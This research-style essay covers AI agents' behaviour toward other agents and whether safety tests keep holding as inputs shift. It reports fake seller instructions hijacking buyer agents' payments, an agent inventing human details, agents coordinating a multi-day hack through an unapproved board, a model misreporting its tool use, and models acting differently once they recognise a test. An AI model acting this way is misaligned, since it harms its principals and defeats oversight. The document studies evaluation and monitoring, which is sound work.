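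The agents did fairly well when the search tool gave them the three best-matching businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did worse but still beat a simple rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, did poorly with either kind of search. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought from businesses indiscriminately.

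When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown.

The agents' tendency to accept the first offer likely contributed. Across all models, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but in their own results GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

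Taking the first offer would harm customers when better offers come later, though not when all the offers are equally good. It would also reward businesses for replying fast. A human seller who needs ten minutes to write an offer would probably lose nearly every sale to an agent that replies in seconds. The experiment had no human sellers, so this is an inference from the order effect.

Dishonest sellers affected some models much more than others. The researchers gave some businesses misleading descriptions, with fake awards, fake reviews or text posing as instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable, and the fake instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. Such text can influence a buyer's agent whether a person or a model wrote it, as in earlier findings on machine-written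 product descriptions.

### Bargaining for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then haggled with one another in a chat channel for a week, without human intervention. In the version of the market that counted, the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later exchanged the goods.

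Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and items. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5. This random assignment makes the comparison between models unusually good:

| Outcome | Advantage of Opus 4.5 over Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price as a seller, same item | $2.68 higher |
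| Price as a buyer, same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sells | 7 points higher, not statistically significant |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model's advantage was roughly 12% to 13% of the price per deal. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimate for the same item, so part of it probably comes from differences in the items traded.

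Anthropic says that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Average fairness ratings were almost identical for deals made by Haiku (4.06) and Opus (4.05), on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. When 28 people who had used both models ranked their results, 17 preferred the Opus version and 11 the Haiku version. Random ranking would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The result is therefore consistent with people noticing no difference, but 28 people are too few to rule out a fairly clear preference for Opus.

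Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. People who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic had accounted for their higher asking prices.

The agents also sometimes wrote as if they were people. One apologized for a late reply because "life got busy with moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects Claude was playing a human online. A model trained on human conversations may invent such details even when both parties are AI systems, and the other agent could take them as facts about the seller.

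Anthropic sells both models, and a result that favors the more expensive one benefits its business. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat one another. A company that negotiates with strangers might gain more from a stronger model, or it might gain nothing because the other side buys one too. No employees negotiated for themselves in the experiment, so it can't show whether Claude bargains harder against AI or against people.

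### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) analyzed 290,251 posts by 38,830 accounts and about 1.84 million comments by 18,285 accounts, covering the period from the site's launch to February 8, 2026. Accounts that commented did so roughly 100 times on average, and about 81% of posts received a comment. No small set of accounts stayed dominant from day to day, which suggests that the agents had not developed lasting leaders.

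Agents can post many comments without having conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether many accounts were reacting to the same visible posts without engaging with one another. It concludes that the activity is either a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange, or a form of social behavior that differs sharply from human conversation.

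The amount of interaction also depends on the sample. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting and colleagues (2026) planned to collect 10,000 posts, but access limits left them with 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. Their sample had 1.9 comments per post, compared with 6.3 in the larger dataset. They also doubt that comparisons with human networks are useful, because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating.

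*When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook and describes two spam campaigns, but the number of classes doesn't show what share of posts was malicious. It is also unclear how much of this activity came from agents acting on their own. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz whose title calls Moltbook a social network that "any human can control". Moltbook therefore shows what an agent can encounter when it reads the site, but it is poor evidence of how agents behave with one another when no human is directing them.

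### The July 2026 incident

There is better evidence that agents can coordinate without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the board even though each ran in its own isolated computing environment. One agent suspected another of malicious activity and decided not to take part, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report.

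## Do earlier tests still hold when the inputs have changed?

If a model's weights are fixed, it will respond to a given input next month as it does now, apart from random variation. But a test result is an average over many inputs, and the average can change when the mix does. Fixed weights therefore only partly justify the usual inference that a model that behaved well on past inputs will behave well on future ones. How much the average changes depends on how differently the model behaves with machine-written text or AI counterparts, and past tests may contain very little evidence about that.

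### The failure rate of a mixture

Let h be the share of human inputs on which a model fails, m the share of machine inputs on which it fails, and s the machine share of all its inputs. The overall failure rate is

R = (1 − s) · h + s · m

Suppose h is 0.1% and m is 0.5% (invented numbers):

| Machine share of inputs | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that involve machine inputs |
|---|---|---|
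| 10% | 0.14% | 36% |
| 30% | 0.22% | 68% |
| 50% | 0.30% | 83% |

When the machine share of inputs rises from 10% to 30%, the model fails 57% more often, although it handles each kind of input as well as before. If it failed less often on machine inputs than on human ones, the same rise would make failures rarer. One model can show both patterns, because its failure rates on human and machine inputs depend on the kind of failure. For example, an AI agent's clear instructions might cause fewer misunderstandings, while its persistence leads the model to make more unwise concessions.

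R always lies between h and m. A tester who knows that both are low therefore doesn't need to know s.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a change in the mix of inputs can matter. The researchers tested programs that sort requests to a virtual assistant by topic and act only when a confidence score is high enough, aiming for 90% of accepted answers to be correct. In the evaluation data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted none of the topics. When the researchers raised that share to 30% and kept the same confidence threshold, only 75.3% of accepted answers were correct. The added requests weren't machine-written, but a rise in out-of-scope requests written by machines could lower accuracy in the same way.

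### A clean record with few AI counterparts

The table assumes that the tester knows m, but often the only evidence is a record without failures. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent interactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n.

If a model completes 10,000 interactions without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. But if only 100 of those interactions involved AI counterparts, the upper bound for that group is about 3%. A model that failed in 3% of interactions with AI counterparts and never in others would have an overall failure rate of 0.03%, so it could still complete all 10,000 without a failure. If the share of interactions involving AI counterparts then rose from 1% to 30%, the overall rate would rise 30-fold, to 0.9%.

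This is a worst case, and m could also be lower than h. Existing experiments don't show which is higher, since most of those with AI counterparts have no human comparison. The bound also assumes independent interactions. We learn less about AI counterparts in general from a hundred conversations with the same shopping agent than from a hundred with different agents.

OpenAI similarly cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

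### Reweighting old results

If the mix has changed, a tester can try to correct the old results instead of collecting new ones. The usual method, which *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, gives each old test a weight:

w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was in the old tests)

The new failure rate is then the weighted average of the old results. Suppose AI counterparts made up 1% of 10,000 old tests and now make up 30% of interactions. Each old test with an AI counterpart gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, and each test with a person gets 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71.

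The weights correct the mix but add no information about AI counterparts. A single failure among the 100 old tests with AI counterparts would raise the estimated overall failure rate by 0.3 percentage points. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 1,050, so the 10,000 weighted tests give roughly the same precision as 1,050 equally weighted ones.

Tempering the weights reduces this instability. For example, raising each weight to the power 0.5 turns a weight of 30 into about 5.5. The estimate then depends less on a few old tests, but it also corrects less for the change in the mix.

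If the old tests included no AI counterparts, the formula divides by zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) formally states the requirement that every input that can occur now must have had at least some minimum probability in the old data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a medical dataset with no women. Reweighting the men's records cannot show how well a model works for women.

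A type of input that was rare in earlier tests can cause more trouble than one that was missing, because the software still produces an answer. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models after a shift, includes a simulation with 10,000 old and 10,000 new data points. All the new points had an irrelevant feature that only a few old points shared. A program that estimated weights by learning to tell old points from new ones gave those few points enormous weights. When they were rare enough, the reweighted estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Something similar could happen if today's agents all use a message format that was rare in earlier tests.

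Reweighting also assumes that the model fails as often as before on each kind of input. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this assumption on predictions of which customers would leave a service. Reweighting gave accurate estimates when the mix of customers changed. It was much less accurate when a data fault changed customers' recorded activity but their behavior stayed the same. The inputs alone don't show which kind of change has occurred.

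Priye and colleagues found the same limit. When 30% of requests were out of scope, exact reweighting raised the share of answers that were correct from 75.3% to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another test, they left the inputs unchanged and turned some confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting could not help because the mix of inputs had not changed. When they changed 5% in this way, recalibrating with newly labeled data restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but the program answered only about half of all requests. At 10%, the recalibrated program answered no requests.

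For AI counterparts, both the mix and the failure rates are likely to change. New agents behave differently from old ones, so even a large set of conversations with last year's agents may give the wrong value of m for this year's.

### When outputs change later inputs

A model's own outputs can also affect what it encounters later. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence the outcomes being predicted. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank then charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely.

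They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when a model with weights θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on that data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Tests before release use data that arose while an earlier model, θ₀, was deployed. They measure the loss of the new model, θ, on D(θ₀), but its users will experience its loss on D(θ). The two losses can differ even if the test was large and well designed.

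In one of the paper's examples, an event would have a 70% probability without any influence from the model, and a model trained on past data correctly predicts 70%. Acting on a prediction raises the probability by a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, so the actual probability becomes 74%. Retraining would move the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. A deployed model with fixed weights continues to predict 70%.

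Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same distribution. That assumption fits a bank's loans better than the web, where machine-written pages accumulate. A coding agent likewise reads more of its own code after a year on a project than after a week. A test result from the first month of deployment may therefore not hold in the twelfth, even if the model stays the same.

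OpenAI has measured something close to the gap between D(θ₀) and D(θ). In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a model write the next reply. They tested GPT-5.4 on users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and on users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use, its rates on the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. The differences may partly reflect changes in users and events between the two periods, so the effect of the model's own outputs may have been smaller.

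### Copies that fail together

The overall failure rate doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of receiving a message that makes the model fail. If the messages are unrelated, about one company has a failure on a typical day. If all the companies receive the same message on the same day, perhaps because a popular shopping agent was updated, there are no failures on most days, but about once in 1,000 days every company has one. The average is the same, but the second case is much harder to handle and much less likely to show up in a short test.

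*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal analysis of this problem. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would.

Copies of one model do make many of the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies answer forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.68 between their errors. For N forecasters with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

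N / [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The margin of error was about 5 points, so the market may not have been worse than the single copy, but it showed no benefit from the extra participants.

Using models from several developers helps less than one might expect, though some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Because the same outcome is subtracted from each forecast, the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events occurred and two forecasters guessed independently around 50%, with a standard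 deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a better measure, which counts only multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

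Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, so the rejections may not all have been errors. Still, a company that buys a second model as a safeguard should check how often the two fail on the same inputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a system is.

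### The case for stability

Older tests may well remain useful, partly because models may already be familiar with machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues describe the public web as the largest source of training text for language models, so training on recent pages exposes a model to a lot of text written by other models. This familiarity could make m close to h and weaken newer models' preference for machine-written product descriptions.

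But familiarity with a kind of text doesn't guarantee a good response to it. A model can have read thousands of scam emails and still follow the instructions in the next one. Training data is also older than the text a model encounters in use. A model whose data ended in January 2025 learned from a web that was about 11% machine-written, but by August 2026 the machine-written share of the web it searched had more than doubled. Private exchanges between agents are probably even rarer in its training data.

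Accuracy can also hold up when the inputs change. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, it stayed near 70% even when machine-written documents filled most of the search results. But models from the GPT-5 family wrote the documents, answered the questions and judged the answers, and one of them also served as a ranker, so a different mix of models could give a different result. The test was also too small to measure rare failures. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for accuracy is about 3 points, while the invented example above is a rise of 0.08 points.

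The ChatGPT data provide stronger support for stability. As a baseline, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, and their much more elaborate simulation did no better overall. Conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public dataset, were still somewhat useful, giving predictions that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

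In the same data, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Rates also typically varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. More importantly, the ChatGPT data leave out business accounts, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with attached files. AI agents and machine-written documents are especially likely to arrive through those channels, so the apparent stability mostly applies to people typing into a chat window.

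A model may also be replaced before its inputs have changed much. The researchers sampled GPT-5 traffic over about 14 weeks and GPT-5.1 traffic over four, and each period ended just before the next model's began. The machine-written share of the web has recently been rising by about 4 percentage points every half year. With the invented failure rates, the same rise in the machine-written share of a model's inputs would increase R only from 0.14% to about 0.16%.

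This seems a fair reason not to worry about a test that is a few months old for a chatbot that searches the web, but it is less convincing for agents. A company can turn a chatbot into a coding agent overnight, which changes the weights of all its input channels. Counterparts can also change quickly, as the surge in agent requests in autumn 2026 showed. If m were 3%, which 100 clean interactions can't rule out, a 4-point rise in the machine share would add about 0.12 points to R. Replacing the model doesn't help if the developer tests the new one on the old inputs.

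Monitoring can catch a problem that testing missed, but it works best for common failures and large services. A company that knows its failure rate used to be 0.14% would have to check about 16,000 interactions to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 0.22%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is easy for OpenAI, which analyzed 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations with an automated grader, but hard for a small firm whose staff read transcripts. In the experiments by Priye and colleagues, a monitor that had made 2,000 checks caught a 2.5% shift in outcomes only 11.3% of the time. Monitoring also detects a problem only after users have experienced failures.

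### Better evidence from new tests

The most direct remedy is to test on current inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem that, for learning under a shift, no amount of labeled old data can replace a sample of the new inputs. The theorem concerns training, but testers have the same problem when the old data don't reveal which inputs now occur.

Williams and colleagues' method does this with real traffic. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least 1.5 times, the method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's older tests on deliberately difficult prompts, which were right in 54%. Its predictions can still be far off. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest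 errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering could reduce.

Real inputs also make a test harder for a model to recognize. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from ordinary use, it recognized 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so a good result on artificial inputs may not carry over to real ones, even before the mix of inputs changes.

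A small change to the method would isolate the effect of new inputs. The tester would run the same model, with the same system prompt and tools, on conversations from this month and from a year ago, and compare the failure rates. Unlike the weekly data, the results would not be affected by system-prompt updates.

The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how an exchange between two agents would develop. Simulating the other side may help. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools that Codex calls, using the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool outputs. A judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A tester could try imitating AI counterparts in a similar way and check the result against real conversations with agents.

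A tester who reports results by counterpart type could fix the thin evidence described earlier by sampling 5,000 interactions with people and 5,000 with AI agents. A sample of 10,000 in their natural proportions would include only 100 with AI agents. If the model never failed in the split sample, both failure rates would be below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. R lies between the two rates, so the same bound would hold for any future mix, as long as the agents themselves don't change.

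Finer categories cost more. Priye and colleagues calculated how many examples each group needs to show that a system's error rate is below 10%. They assumed a true rate of 5% and wanted each group to have an 80% chance of passing:

| Number of groups | Examples per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

More groups mean more chances for one to pass by luck, so each group needs more examples. The margin affects the number needed even more. With 50 groups and a true error rate of 9%, each group would need 13,407 examples. A tester could reasonably start with people, agents built on the same model, and agents built on other models, and add more groups only where the results differ.

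Testers who use a model to grade answers also need to allow for shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Testers could estimate the size of this effect by having people check some of the grades for each type of counterpart.

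OpenAI's recent tests already include current inputs. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra responded more safely than Sol to difficult requests taken from real use. Average results like these would be more informative if OpenAI reported tasks from people separately from tasks from other agents.

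Repeating the tests also matters. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with real traffic from 7 to 21 days after release, which is a useful check on the predictions but too early to detect most changes in the inputs. A developer could repeat the measurement every quarter while a model is in use, and whenever the model gets a new tool or starts interacting with a new, widely used agent.
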